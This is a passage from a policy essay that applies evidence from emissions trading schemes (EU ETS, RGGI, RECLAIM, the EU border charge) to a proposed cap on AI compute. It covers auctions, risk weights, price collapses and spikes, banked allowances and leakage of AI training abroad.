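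Gan's model of the AI race has no allowances or trading, but it helps explain what labs would pay for. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of everything at stake. If they are level, each has a one-third chance of winning it, and a one-year lead raises the leader's chance to 55%.

As described earlier, the labs finish in 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6% if each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety, as in Gan's main scenario. The earlier figure of 4.1% assumes 25%.

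The gap arises because a racing lab gains privately from speed. When the labs are level, Gan's equations imply that finishing one month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%, ignoring the added danger. Only 0.25 points of this come from getting the money sooner. The other 2.5 points come from a better chance of winning the prize, and the other labs lose what this lab gains. When the lab considers the danger, it counts only its own losses, which are a third of the total.

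At an auction, labs would bid mostly for the chance to beat each other. The highest bidder would tend to be the lab with the most to gain from winning, or the one that worried least about catastrophe. A careful lab could still win, but its care would help it little in the bidding, since most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to others.

Users outside the race would suffer too. Suppose an allowance lets a lab do ordinary work worth $20 million and also raises its chance of winning a $100 billion prize by a tenth of a percentage point. That added chance is worth $100 million, so the lab would pay up to $120 million for the allowance. A university that could put the same compute to a use worth $50 million would be outbid, which is the opposite of what Bornstein and Bedi want.

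Trading can also undo the benefit of one lab's restraint. In Gan's model without a cap, if one lab almost stops its research, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Under a binding cap, a lab that slowed down and sold its spare allowances would let its rivals do more research. Its restraint would lower the total only if it left those allowances unused and gave up the income from selling them.

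Gan's numbers are much less certain than the basic incentive, because he chose the strength of the contest to fit an assumed level of research. If a lead mattered half as much, the labs would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would take less than 15 months and the chance would be 81%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain.

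The 69-month figure is especially hard to apply to a compute cap. The common rule would leave only 0.06% of compute for research, which is close to a complete halt. Labs still finish in the model because their total compute doubles every six months, growing nearly 2,900-fold over the period. A cap on total compute would prevent that growth. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers in the meantime.

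### Auctions, holding limits and risk weights

Trading could still work despite these problems. An auction would deal with windfall profits and let newcomers buy allowances on the same terms as established labs. A few large bidders could still offer less than the allowances are worth to them, even without an explicit agreement, but a reserve price would limit how far they could push the price down.

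Montero proposes a more thorough remedy, an auction in which every company pays the same price per allowance and then gets part of its money back, so that its final payment equals the value its allowances would have had to the other bidders. Honest bidding is then a company's best choice, even if some of the others form a cartel. In a simulation with five polluters on a Chilean river, this auction achieved the same water quality as a uniform standard at about a third of the cleanup cost. But the method assumes that each bidder cares only about its own allowances. AI labs would also care which rivals got the rest, so honest bidding might no longer be their best choice.

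A limit on the share of allowances any one company can hold would make it harder to corner the market. If the limit were 30%, for example, at least four companies would have to share the allowances. The limit would have to apply to a company together with its subsidiaries and close partners. It would also block some useful trades, including sales to an unusually safe lab.

Holding limits could even make the race worse. In Gan's model, two racing labs have a 53% chance of causing a catastrophe, three have a 75% chance and four have an 81% chance, because each lab must beat more rivals to win the prize. So letting one lab buy out another might reduce the danger. But a government might reasonably fear leaving such powerful technology to one or two companies, and the model doesn't count concentrated power as a harm. Holding limits are therefore easier to justify as protection against monopoly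 than as a safety measure.

Risk weights address the safety problem more directly. Suppose a careless lab would pay $120 million to use one more unit of compute and a careful lab would pay $60 million. Without weights, the careless lab wins. If the careless lab needs five allowances per unit and the careful lab needs one, the careless lab can offer only $24 million per allowance, and the careful lab outbids it. Any weight above two would have the same effect, because the careless lab would pay twice as much for the compute. If the regulator wants the careful lab to win, the weight therefore has to reflect how much more the careless lab stands to gain, as well as how much more dangerous it is.

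That requires more than keeping total risk constant, which needs only a weight that matches the danger. If the careless lab were 1.5 times as dangerous and had the matching weight, it would still win the auction, at $80 million per allowance. A government that did not want such a lab to expand would have to limit the lab's compute directly, however much the lab was willing to pay.

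## Keeping the allowance price from collapsing or spiking

The price of allowances determines how much a company gains by needing fewer of them, however the regulator hands them out. Regulators of emissions markets have struggled to keep that price at a useful level. In the EU, it fell almost to zero within three years. In southern California, it rose more than tenfold in one year, and the regulator pulled the largest power plants out of the market.

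### The EU price since 2005

EU allowances cost about €30 in April 2006, just before the first emissions figures revealed the surplus. The price fell sharply that spring and kept falling, to a few cents by the end of 2007. Companies could not carry allowances from the pilot phase into the next one, so leftover allowances were about to become worthless. Meanwhile, traders were paying more than €20 for allowances valid from 2008.

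From 2008, companies could bank spare allowances for later years, when they might be valuable. This kept the price from reaching zero again but didn't prevent a long slump. The later prices in the table come from the study by Koch and colleagues cited below, Vivid Economics' *Review of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2021), and *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026) by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator.

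| Date | Price of one allowance |
|---|---|
| April 2006 | about €30 |
| December 2007 | a few cents |
| Mid-2008 | almost €30 |
| Mid-2013 | under €5 |
| Until 2018 | under €10 |
| 2023 average | €83 |
| 2024 average | €65 |
| 2025 average | €74 |
| January 2026 (peak) | €90 |
| March 2026 (low) | €64 |

Koch, Fuss and colleagues (2014), in *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*, tested the three usual explanations for the slump against price data: the recession, subsidies for renewable power and cheap foreign credits. Economic activity and the growth of wind and solar power were reliably linked to the price, but foreign credits were not. About 90% of the variation in price changes remained unexplained. *Carbon price drop*, a summary from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK), concludes that recession and renewables caused at most 10% of the decline, and suggests that uncertainty about future laws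 may account for some of the rest.

The statistics don't fully support that conclusion, because a factor that explains little of a price's short-run movement can still explain much of its decline over five years. But the suggestion about future laws is plausible. When companies can save allowances, today's price depends on what people expect an allowance to be worth in ten years, which depends on whether they trust governments to keep the cap tight. The recession and the credits created most of the surplus, but traders who were sure the cap would be strict in the 2020s would have paid more than €5 for an allowance to save.

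A low price matters even if emissions stay under the cap, because it affects which power stations companies build, and those last for decades. At the emission rates given earlier, a price of €5 gives gas an advantage over coal of less than €2 per megawatt-hour, compared with about €27 at the 2025 average price of €74. Vivid Economics judges that the low price weakened the incentive to invest in cleaner technology. Bayer and Aklin found that emissions were still lower than they would have been without the scheme, possibly because companies were preparing for stricter limits. Some cuts are also cheap enough to make at €5.

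### Withholding surplus allowances

The EU first tried to raise the price by postponing auctions. It held back 400 million allowances in 2014, 300 million in 2015 and 200 million in 2016, intending to sell them by the end of the decade. The price stayed below €10. This isn't surprising, because traders who can save allowances care about the total supply over many years, and the delay didn't change that total.

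The second repair was the Market Stability Reserve, which started in 2019 and took in the 900 million postponed allowances. Each year, the European Commission counts the unused allowances in circulation at the end of December. The count determines how many allowances the Commission withholds from auctions, or adds to them, over the 12 months starting the following September.

| Unused allowances in circulation | What the Commission does |
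|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withholds 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withholds the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Below 400 million | Auctions an extra 100 million from the reserve |

For example, the count for 2025 was 1,023 million, so the European Commission is withholding 190 million allowances between September 2026 and August 2027.

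The rule in the second row of the table corrects a flaw in the original rules. Vivid Economics pointed out that the Commission would have withheld nothing at a count of 830 million allowances, but 200 million at a count of 835 million. A small data error could therefore have removed a fifth of a year's auctions. Under the current rules, the amount withheld rises smoothly from zero.

The reserve is also slow. If a recession strikes in one year, the European Commission publishes the count in the middle of the next and finishes the first adjustment at least 20 months after the shock. At a rate of 24%, the reserve takes three years to absorb half of the extra surplus. In July 2026 the Commission proposed lowering the rate to 12%. Vivid Economics estimates that absorbing half would take five years at that rate.

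A more basic problem is that the count does not show why companies hold spare allowances. They may have more than they need, or they may be saving them because they expect a shortage. In the second case, the Commission would be withholding allowances from a market that was already tight.

The price began to recover in 2018, before the reserve was operating. Vivid Economics attributes the recovery partly to the reserve and partly to postponed auctions, limits on foreign credits and plans for a faster decline in the cap. Expectations about the rules still move the price. It fell 29% between January and March 2026, and ESMA says that a pending review of the scheme and conflict in the Middle East, which was raising energy prices, may have contributed.

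### What cancellation changes

The waterbed effect described earlier also applies to cuts by a single company. If a cement maker installs a cleaner kiln and sells the 100,000 allowances it no longer needs, other companies eventually use them, so total emissions under a fixed cap stay the same.

In 2018 the EU partly changed this by deciding to cancel some of the allowances in the reserve. The cement maker's spare allowances now add to the number in circulation, so the Commission may withhold more the following year. If the reserve then exceeds its limit, the Commission cancels the excess.

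How much the cement maker's cut reduces total emissions depends on its timing. Bruninx and Ovaere measure this effect by dividing the change in total emissions by the change in demand for allowances. The ratio is zero under a fixed cap. Under the 2018 rules, it approaches one for an early cut if the surplus stays large enough for the Commission to keep withholding allowances for decades. Once the surplus falls below 833 million allowances, a new cut has no direct effect on cancellation.

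Under the newer rules, cutting emissions by one tonne can remove more than one allowance. Suppose the count of surplus allowances is in the middle band, between 833 and 1,096 million, as the EU's is now, and a company cuts one tonne this year. The count rises by one, so the Commission withholds one more allowance, starting next September. By next December it has withheld only a third of that allowance. The count is still two thirds of an allowance higher because of the cut, so the Commission withholds another two thirds the year after. In total, the one-tonne cut has removed 1.67 allowances.

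A cut that a government announces far in advance can instead raise total emissions over the life of the scheme. If the government promises to close coal plants in 2035, traders expect allowances to be cheap then, so the price falls today. Companies then emit more today, which leaves fewer spare allowances for the Commission to cancel.

Cancellation has also been hard to settle politically. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending it. The European Parliament and national governments agreed in October to keep it but raise the reserve's limit from 400 million to 700 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November, and *Reform von CO₂-Emissionshandel* (Szombathy, 2026) reports that only formal adoption by the governments remained. The reserve held 400 million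 allowances at the start of 2026 and should take in about 247 million during the year. The Commission would cancel all of that intake under the old limit but none of it under the new one.

### Price triggers in RGGI

RGGI's member states adjust the supply of allowances in response to their price. At the first auctions, in 2008 and 2009, allowances sold for about $3. The price then fell to the reserve price of just under $2 and stayed there until the end of 2012. The states held back the allowances that nobody would buy at that price, so polluters still had to pay for allowances even though the cap was loose.

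In 2014 the states added a cost containment reserve, a stock of extra allowances that they sell if the auction price reaches a trigger. The trigger was $4 in the first year and $10 by 2017. The states sold all 5 million reserve allowances for 2014 at that year's first auction, and all 10 million for 2015 during that year. These allowances come on top of the cap, so selling them to hold down the price permits more emissions.

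The price then fell from $7.50 at the end of 2015 to about $2.50 in the middle of 2017. Since 2021, most of the states have had an emissions containment reserve to deal with such falls. If the price drops below a second trigger, initially $6, they permanently withhold up to 10% of their allowances. The states have decided to replace this reserve with a higher reserve price from 2027.

A price trigger works on the day of the auction, whereas the EU's count doesn't take effect until the following autumn. With a price trigger, regulators are also less likely to mistake the reason for a surplus. If companies are saving allowances because they expect a shortage, the price will be high, and the states won't withhold any.

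### The spike in southern California

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) started in 1994 and capped nitrogen oxide emissions from power plants, refineries and factories around Los Angeles. The cap was loose at first and tightened each year. While allowances were cheap, most power plants put off installing pollution controls.

In 2000 the cap finally became tight, just as California ran short of electricity. Old gas-fired plants near Los Angeles ran far more than planned and needed allowances for every hour, and their owners couldn't install pollution controls in time. Allowances were valid for only one year, so nobody had saved any to sell. The average price rose from a little over $4,000 a ton in 1999 to about $45,000 in 2000, and emissions exceeded the cap.

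In May 2001 the regulator suspended trading for the largest power plants and ordered them to install controls. They had to pay $15,000 for each ton above their own allocation, and did not rejoin the market until 2007. The early price slump helped cause the spike, because the plants would have needed fewer allowances if a higher price had led them to install controls in the 1990s.

### Slumps and spikes in an AI market

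Christoph's risk weights would give developers much less reason to improve their safeguards if the permit price collapsed. In the earlier example, better safeguards saved a developer $70 million when a permit cost $1 million. At $10,000 a permit, the same improvement would save $700,000, perhaps the cost of one senior researcher.

European manufacturers seem to have kept investing through years of low prices because they expected to be in business when the price rose. AI labs have less reason to do so. If a lab believes the decisive part of the race will last 18 months, the price of an allowance in five years hardly matters to it.

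The labs could then repeat RECLAIM's experience. Over a few slack years, they would neglect methods for doing the same work at lower risk. When demand jumped, they couldn't get those methods at short notice, just as the power plants couldn't get pollution controls. In Gan's scenario, safety research takes months to lower the hazard much, even with all of a company's compute.

A regulator would come under pressure to release more allowances, and emissions schemes increasingly promise in advance to do so. The EU plans to open a second carbon market, for buildings and road transport, in 2028, and may release extra allowances if the price there exceeds €45 in 2020 prices. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) reports that ministers doubled the number it may release from 20 million to 40 million in October 2026.

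Releasing extra allowances when the price spikes would work poorly for AI. If demand for compute doubles every six months, an extra 10% of allowances covers about 25 days of growth, after which the regulator faces the same pressure. A government can offset extra carbon by issuing fewer allowances later, but it can't reverse the training of a dangerous model. A release would also loosen the cap when it is most needed, because the most likely cause of a sudden price rise is a discovery that makes AI much more powerful.

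If the regulator is concerned that hospitals or universities can no longer afford compute, it could set aside a small stock of allowances for running existing models. That would be safer than giving everyone more allowances, although auditors would have to check that nobody used the reserved ones for training.

### Saved allowances and idle chips

AI differs most from carbon in the effect of banking, which means saving allowances for later use. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage in 2030 as in 2026, so a company that banks an allowance only delays the harm. Banking also steadies the price, and RECLAIM suffered from not having it.

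EU companies hold enough unused allowances to cover almost a year of emissions, but they couldn't emit two years' worth in one month because they don't have the furnaces or the customers. An AI company, however, can switch its chips within a day from serving customers to training a new model.

Suppose a lab receives ten compute allowances a month, uses five and saves five. After a year it has saved 60. If it has enough chips, it can use 70 allowances in the next month, seven times the rate the regulator meant to permit. A cap on all computing would force the lab to keep most of those chips idle in the meantime, which is expensive. Under a cap on training alone, like Christoph's, the lab could use them to serve paying customers until it wanted them for training.

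Saving compute can also raise the total danger. In Gan's racing model, as calculated earlier, a unit of compute is about six times as dangerous in the last three of the 18 months as it was before. If labs saved a quarter of the compute they would have used in the first 15 months and spent it in the last three, total hazard would rise by about 31%. The chance of catastrophe would go from 75% to 84%, although no lab had used any more compute overall. (This assumes that the danger of a unit depends only on the date.)

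Risk allowances avoid this in principle, because a given number permits the same total hazard whether a company uses them over a year or in one month. But that holds only if assessors measure the hazard correctly, and they would probably be least accurate when a company suddenly trained a model unlike any they had seen. Using many allowances at once also leaves no time to notice warning signs in one model before the company trains the next.

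AI Futures Project worries about a burst that doesn't require saved allowances. During an international agreement to slow AI down, companies and governments may accumulate chips that they aren't using to improve AI. The group calls this "dry tinder", because the chips could drive very rapid progress if the agreement ended. If companies had been limited to using 5% of their compute to make models more capable, and then returned to the 50% that racing labs use in Gan's model, the compute for that work would increase tenfold at once. They might also have stockpiled training data and found more efficient methods in the meantime.

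This worry led the group to include "mutually assured compute destruction" in *AI 2040*, presumably so that a country that broke the agreement couldn't keep its chips. The group considers this less important for limits within one country, which it expects to gain a year or so at most. An agreement that holds for a decade lets much more unused computing power build up. A slowdown can still be worthwhile because researchers can use the time to make AI safer, but a cap can leave the world in greater danger when it ends than when it began.

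### Expiry dates, price floors and rate limits

Expiry dates would limit how many allowances a lab could hoard. If allowances lapsed after three months, the lab that saves five a month could never hold more than 15 saved ones, and its largest burst would be 25 units instead of 70. But expiry dates made the EU's pilot-phase allowances worthless and left RECLAIM with no reserve of saved allowances. They also encourage waste, because a lab with allowances about to lapse might start a training run it would otherwise have skipped.

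A gentler rule would shrink saved allowances by, say, 10% each month. The same lab would then have about 36 after a year instead of 60, and could never accumulate more than 50. The price would be less likely to collapse on a particular date. Either rule makes saving less attractive. Companies may already distrust savings that depend on politics, since later rules made banked sulphur allowances almost worthless.

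A price floor, set as a reserve price at auction, limits how far allowance prices can fall. RGGI's experience suggests that a reserve price is simple to run and works even when the regulator has badly misjudged the cap. It requires auctions, because a company that received its allowances free can resell them below the floor. RGGI's original floor rose by a few percent a year, which would be far too slow for compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a task by two-thirds each year, a floor of $1 million per unit would, after three years, add only about $37,000 to the cost of a task that originally needed one unit. The floor would have to triple every year to keep the same effect, and companies that use compute for harmless purposes would pay it too.

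Neither measure directly limits how fast a company can use its allowances. That requires a rate limit, which caps how many a company may use in any month, however many it holds. With a limit of 15 units a month, the lab in the example would need a year to use up its 60 saved allowances. AI Futures Project's monthly risk ceiling is a limit of this kind. It could work alongside tradable allowances, which would fix total risk while the ceiling limited how much of it a company may run in a month.

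Rate limits also have drawbacks. Training runs are uneven, so a limit tight enough to prevent a dangerous burst would also delay some harmless large runs. Companies would gain less from trading, because a lab near its limit couldn't use allowances it bought. And the regulator would need to know each month what every lab was doing, while emissions schemes can rely on yearly reports.

Allowance rules cannot restrain a burst of training after the rules have ended. The only protection then is for companies to have fewer chips that they can quickly turn to training. Governments could limit how many chips companies accumulate, as *AI 2040* proposes. They could also require the "inference-only retrofitting" that AI Futures Project suggests for verification, which means modifying data centres to run finished models but not train new ones. If the changes were slow to undo, governments would have some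 time to respond. These restrictions would also burden everyone who had a harmless reason to train a model.

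## Stopping activity from moving outside the cap

Rate limits and chip limits restrain only the companies that a scheme covers. If a cap makes an activity more expensive in one place, some of it may move elsewhere, which economists call leakage. If a cap cuts emissions by 100 tonnes where it applies and causes 30 more tonnes elsewhere, leakage is 30%. If leakage exceeds 100%, the cap increases total emissions.

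Activity can move outside a cap in several ways. Customers may switch to imports from producers who don't need allowances. A company may keep its old factory but build the next one abroad, or pass work to a sister company outside the scheme. Work may also shift to sites too small for the rules to apply. Finally, a cap can reduce demand for coal or gas, which lowers the price and leads buyers elsewhere to burn more.

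*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed the research on these routes. Models forecast leakage rates from −8% to 90%, averaging 27%, where a negative rate means that emissions outside the cap fell too. Studies of actual outcomes found leakage in American electricity but very little in European trade.

### Electricity in the northeastern United States

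RGGI's power plants share a grid with plants in states that have no carbon cap. When the cost of allowances raises the price of electricity from Maryland, the grid operator can buy more from Pennsylvania within the hour without customers noticing.

Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used detailed generation and transmission data to look for leakage. They compared how heavily plants ran in the RGGI states, in Pennsylvania and Ohio, which can easily export electricity to them, and in states too far away to be affected. After RGGI began, coal plants in its member states ran less and gas plants in the neighbouring states ran more. *Cap-and-trade, clean energy, and negative leakage* (Stump, 2025) reports that they calculated a fall in emissions of 8.8 million tons in the RGGI states and a rise of 4.5 million in Pennsylvania and Ohio, which is a leakage rate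 of 51%. Allowances cost only $2 or $3 at the time.

Even so, total emissions fell by 4.3 million tons because gas is cleaner than the coal it replaced. *Carbon Prices and Fuel Switching*, which looked only at Delaware and Maryland, likewise found that the two states reduced their emissions mainly by burning less coal and letting other states generate more.

*Power sector emissions under tightening carbon dioxide quotas* (Roach and Gittings, 2025) uses data on individual plants and finds that earlier evidence of leakage may be biased, because RGGI can also affect the states that researchers use for comparison. For example, if a comparison state exports less electricity as Pennsylvania exports more, comparing the two exaggerates Pennsylvania's increase. The paper also finds that RGGI's effect on emissions grew after the states cut the cap in 2014, so studies of the early years provide little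 evidence about a tight cap.

RGGI, Inc.'s *CO2 Emissions from Electricity Generation and Imports* (2025) compares 2021–2023 with the three years before the program. Net imports of electricity rose by 5% even though demand fell by 7%. Yet emissions from all the uncapped generation that supplied the region fell by 23%, because that electricity became cleaner. RGGI, Inc. stresses that its figures don't show what caused the rise in imports or the fall in emissions, so they don't establish whether the cap pushed generation outside the region.

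Two forecasts suggest that leakage could be much worse under some conditions. CELP (2021), a research centre at Penn State University, estimated that if Pennsylvania joined RGGI, higher emissions elsewhere would offset 86% of its cuts in carbon dioxide. In *Summary Impact of RGGI on Electricity Prices and Generation Fleet Operation*, the consultants Rudkevich and Tabors (2025) simulated PJM, the grid that serves Pennsylvania and three RGGI states, with an allowance price of $20. That price adds about $8 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from an efficient gas plant in New Jersey but nothing to the cost of coal power further west. In the simulation, coal plants therefore replaced gas plants, and yearly emissions across the grid rose by 2.9 million tons.

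This simulation covers one year and leaves out the RGGI states on other grids, but it shows how leakage can change from mildly helpful to harmful. In the early years, the capped states had coal plants to cut back and their neighbours had gas plants to replace them. Once the capped states have mostly clean plants left, any generation that replaces theirs is likely to be dirtier.

### Manufacturing in Europe

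Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, estimated how much carbon went into making the goods that countries traded, then tested whether industries facing higher costs from the EU scheme imported more or exported less. They measured those costs in four ways and found no evidence of leakage with any of them.

Companies with factories on several continents should find it easiest to move production. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) followed the regional emissions of 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which had sites in the EU scheme. It found no sign that the regulated companies shifted emissions out of Europe, even in energy-intensive industries. This agrees with the French evidence described earlier, in which regulated manufacturers did not start importing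 more carbon-heavy inputs. A few results differ. Chen and colleagues mention a 2024 study that found a small amount of leakage using newer trade data.

Free allowances and low prices are two common explanations for these results. Both probably helped, but neither is enough. A company that receives a fixed number of free allowances can still move production abroad and sell the allowances, so receiving them shouldn't by itself keep the company in Europe. The EU's rule on closures, described earlier, gave companies a stronger reason to stay, although most of the managers in Martin and colleagues' interviews said that free allowances would make no difference.

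Low prices can't fully explain why European manufacturers stayed put either, because companies in China's pilot schemes moved investment elsewhere within about three years at an average price of only $5. Chen and colleagues also found that models with higher carbon prices did not predict more leakage. European manufacturers have other reasons to stay, such as shipping costs, existing factories and nearby customers. Still, nearly all of this evidence comes from years when an allowance cost less than €30, and it may not hold at 2025's average price of €74.

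The clearest evidence of leakage in Chen and colleagues' review concerns new investment. French and German companies in the EU scheme, like the Chinese ones, increased their investment in places without a cap. These studies mostly count subsidiaries or money invested, so they don't measure how much carbon moved. They do suggest that looking only at existing factories can miss leakage, since building a new plant abroad is easier than moving an existing one.

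### The EU's border charge

The EU is replacing free allowances for European producers with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The charge has applied since January 2026 and will reach its full level in 2034, as the free allowances disappear (Neder 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*).

Suppose that making a tonne of imported steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and EU allowances cost €74 a tonne. At the full rate, the importer would owe €148. If the steelmaker had already paid a carbon price of €10 a tonne at home, the bill would fall to €128. The European Commission set detailed rules for these deductions in November 2026 (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Chinese steel will get only a small discount because China gives out most of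 its allowances free.

Importers haven't paid anything yet, because the certificates they must buy for their 2026 imports don't go on sale until 1 February 2027 (Silva, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, 2026). The Commission wants to extend the charge to 180 products made from the covered materials, so that companies can't avoid it by importing finished goods instead of steel. On 1 December 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the charge (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026).

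A border charge has limited influence abroad. Only 0.8% of China's flat steel goes to the EU as goods that the charge covers. Neder estimates that Chinese exporters would owe about €1.4 billion a year in 2034 if their goods had average emissions, but only €303 million if China sent its cleanest products to Europe. European prices would also rise, so in the second case the exporters would make a net gain of €147 million. If China sold the dirtier steel at home, its total emissions wouldn't change.

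Countries that face the charge, including India and South Africa, object that the EU imposed its own carbon price on their exports without their agreement, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

### Whether AI would leak like electricity or like steel

AI computing combines the features of both industries that make leakage easy.

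| | Electricity under RGGI | Manufacturing in the EU | AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How work moves quickly | The grid operator buys from another plant | Customers find another supplier | A company rents chips over the internet |
| How far it can move | To states on connected grids | Worldwide, with shipping costs | Almost anywhere with a good connection |
| What limits a quick move | Spare plants and power lines | Contracts, transport and existing factories | Spare chips elsewhere |
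| What limits a slower move | Building power plants | Building factories | Building data centres and obtaining chips |

In the short run, AI training could move outside a cap much as electricity generation does, by using spare capacity elsewhere. Pennsylvania could supply its neighbours at once because its gas plants were not fully used. A developer could move a training run to any foreign data centre with idle chips, without waiting for a power line. If foreign data centres were full, it would have to outbid their current customers or wait for new data centres to be built.

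Over a few years, the movement of AI activity looks more like companies building new factories abroad, but it could happen much faster. A steelworks lasts for decades, so most of Europe's capacity stays where it is even if every new plant is built elsewhere. If total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, today's data centres will provide a quarter of all compute in a year and less than 2% in three years. The location of new data centres would therefore soon matter more than that of existing ones.

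Large data centres are hard to hide because they take time to build and use a great deal of electricity. A government would usually notice new capacity before anyone could train models on it, and so would have a chance to respond. Electricity regulators rarely have that chance when a grid operator switches plants.

The damage from leakage also depends on who receives the work. In the earlier example of two labs, each unit of compute was five times as dangerous at lab B as at lab A. If a cap makes lab A give up 10 units and an uncapped lab as dangerous as B takes up two, total danger doesn't fall. The leakage rate is 20% measured in compute but 100% measured in hazard. RGGI was lucky that its neighbours replaced coal with gas, and a government shouldn't count on uncapped AI developers being safer than the ones it regulates.

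### Data centres and chips abroad

Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on the electricity or water that data centres use could lead AI companies to move computation abroad to wherever taxes are lowest. A cap would create the same incentive, since having to surrender an allowance works like a tax at the margin.

A cap on training alone could leak even if nobody built new data centers. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the United States, 60 for training and 40 for serving customers, and another 60 abroad that all serve customers. The government limits its American training to 20 units. The company can switch 40 of its foreign units to training and serve their customers from the 40 American units that can no longer be used for training. It then trains as much as before without adding any chips.

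Chips can move outside the cap too. If capped companies buy fewer chips while manufacturers are committed to making a fixed number, manufacturers will lower their prices until uncapped companies buy the rest. A carbon cap similarly makes coal cheaper for everyone outside it.

A tight cap would also encourage smuggling, because a chip is worth more abroad than to an owner without the allowances to run it. If countries inside the cap held 90% of the world's compute and even 2% of their compute were smuggled out, compute in the remaining countries would rise by 18%.

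### Thresholds and uncovered uses

Emissions schemes leave out small sites to reduce paperwork. RGGI, for example, covers only generators of 25 megawatts or more. In modelling studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues, such thresholds push production towards small, unregulated companies that pollute more.

An AI developer may be able to move activity outside the cap without involving another company. If a scheme covers only training runs above 100 units of compute, a developer could do three runs of 40 units, each building on the one before, and use 120 units without needing an allowance. The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to a company's total compute over a year, and to count the compute behind any earlier model that a new one builds on. This is more practical for AI than for factories because so few companies do large-scale training.

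Developers could also disguise research as an uncovered use. AI Futures Project considers this problem in its proposal to make companies spend most of their compute on outside customers. A developer might have a friendly customer use its models to generate training data and send it back, or train on records of what customers did. The proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data, and have auditors inside the companies check that the customers were real.

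These rules would also burden some harmless purchases of outside data. Counting all computing toward the cap would remove the incentive to relabel it, but hospitals and banks that only use finished models would then compete for the same allowances.

### Rivals who catch up

The most common objection to an American cap is that Chinese developers would overtake American ones. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. The best openly available models are Chinese, so open models are at least about that far behind the leading American models. The group estimates that catching up after an American halt would take longer, about a year, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods Americans discovered.

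Those estimates imply that China, working alone, would take a year to make the progress that now takes the leaders four to eight months. A halt in the United States would therefore slow China by roughly one to two thirds. Capping the leaders would also slow rivals outside the cap, because they would have less to copy. This is the opposite of ordinary leakage, in which a cap increases activity elsewhere.

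Carbon caps might have a similar effect by spreading cleaner technology, but that effect is hard to detect. Stump looked for it around RGGI and found that solar power grew strongly in neighbouring states after the program began. But those states had no commercial solar plants before 2007, so she could not say whether RGGI contributed to the growth.

A slowdown should use up the lead more gradually than a halt. Suppose the lead is six months and China on its own moves at half the current pace. If American companies continued at a quarter of that pace, China would need two years to catch up. It would probably take less time, since China could keep copying whatever the Americans released and might speed up as its own AI began to help with research.

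These are the group's judgments, and an error of a few months either way would considerably change a government's options. The estimate also depends on security, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead might soon give China the same abilities. AI Futures Project suggests that slowing development while improving security could even give the United States a larger lead when it matters most.

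A cap on one American company would have none of these advantages. Its domestic rivals are close behind and would mostly carry on, as Gan's model also suggests. A cap in one American state would be nearly as weak if it covered only computing within that state, because companies could use data centres elsewhere.

### Covering companies wherever they compute

The simplest fix is to apply the cap to companies instead of places. An American developer would then need allowances for training in any country, so moving a run abroad, or swapping it with customer service, wouldn't reduce the number of allowances it needs. RGGI couldn't do this because the electricity came from plants in other states that had other owners.

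The rule would have to cover subsidiaries and any outside company that trains models for the developer. In China's pilot schemes, some regulated companies shifted emissions to sister companies outside the cap, although Japanese companies in the Tokyo and Saitama schemes cut emissions at their uncovered sites too. A developer could still move its headquarters, but that is a bigger step than renting foreign chips, and a government could discourage this by requiring allowances from anyone who sells advanced AI in its market.

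Cloud companies could help enforce this by reporting any customer whose chip use passed a certain level, including use at the cloud companies' foreign sites. Regulators could detect a customer who split work between accounts only if cloud companies checked who was behind each account and rival companies reported to the same regulator. The reports would not cover developers who own their chips or foreign cloud companies that refused to take part.

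### Conditions on imports

The United States could treat foreign AI models as the EU treats foreign steel. Before selling a model in the American market, a foreign developer would have to surrender allowances for the compute used to train it, or show that it had already done so under a comparable scheme at home. The EU similarly deducts carbon prices paid abroad, which gives other countries a reason to set up their own schemes.

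The compute used to train a model would be harder to measure than the carbon emitted in making steel. Inspectors can visit a steelworks, and the next tonne it makes will have roughly the same emissions. A training run happens once, possibly months before anyone asks about it. The EU uses standard values when importers lack reliable data, and an AI regulator could similarly assume high compute use for any developer that wouldn't open its records. But a developer could still use the workaround available to Chinese steelmakers, exporting a modest model while training a much larger one for use at home.

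Import rules also do little to prevent a catastrophe, because a dangerous model can threaten the United States without being sold there. They do protect domestic companies from unfair competition, which is worthwhile because it weakens the case for free allowances.

### Limiting the supply of chips

A cap on chip production would reach every buyer, including companies that stayed below a threshold or moved abroad. It would also stop manufacturers from making up for lost sales to capped companies by selling more to uncapped countries. For carbon, Chen and colleagues similarly recommend adding policies that restrict fossil fuel supply, because border charges don't address the fall in fuel prices that a cap can cause.

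Chip production would be an unusually good place to regulate, as long as a few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips. If compute would otherwise double every six months, a cap on new chips would also soon limit total compute, even if existing chips were exempt.

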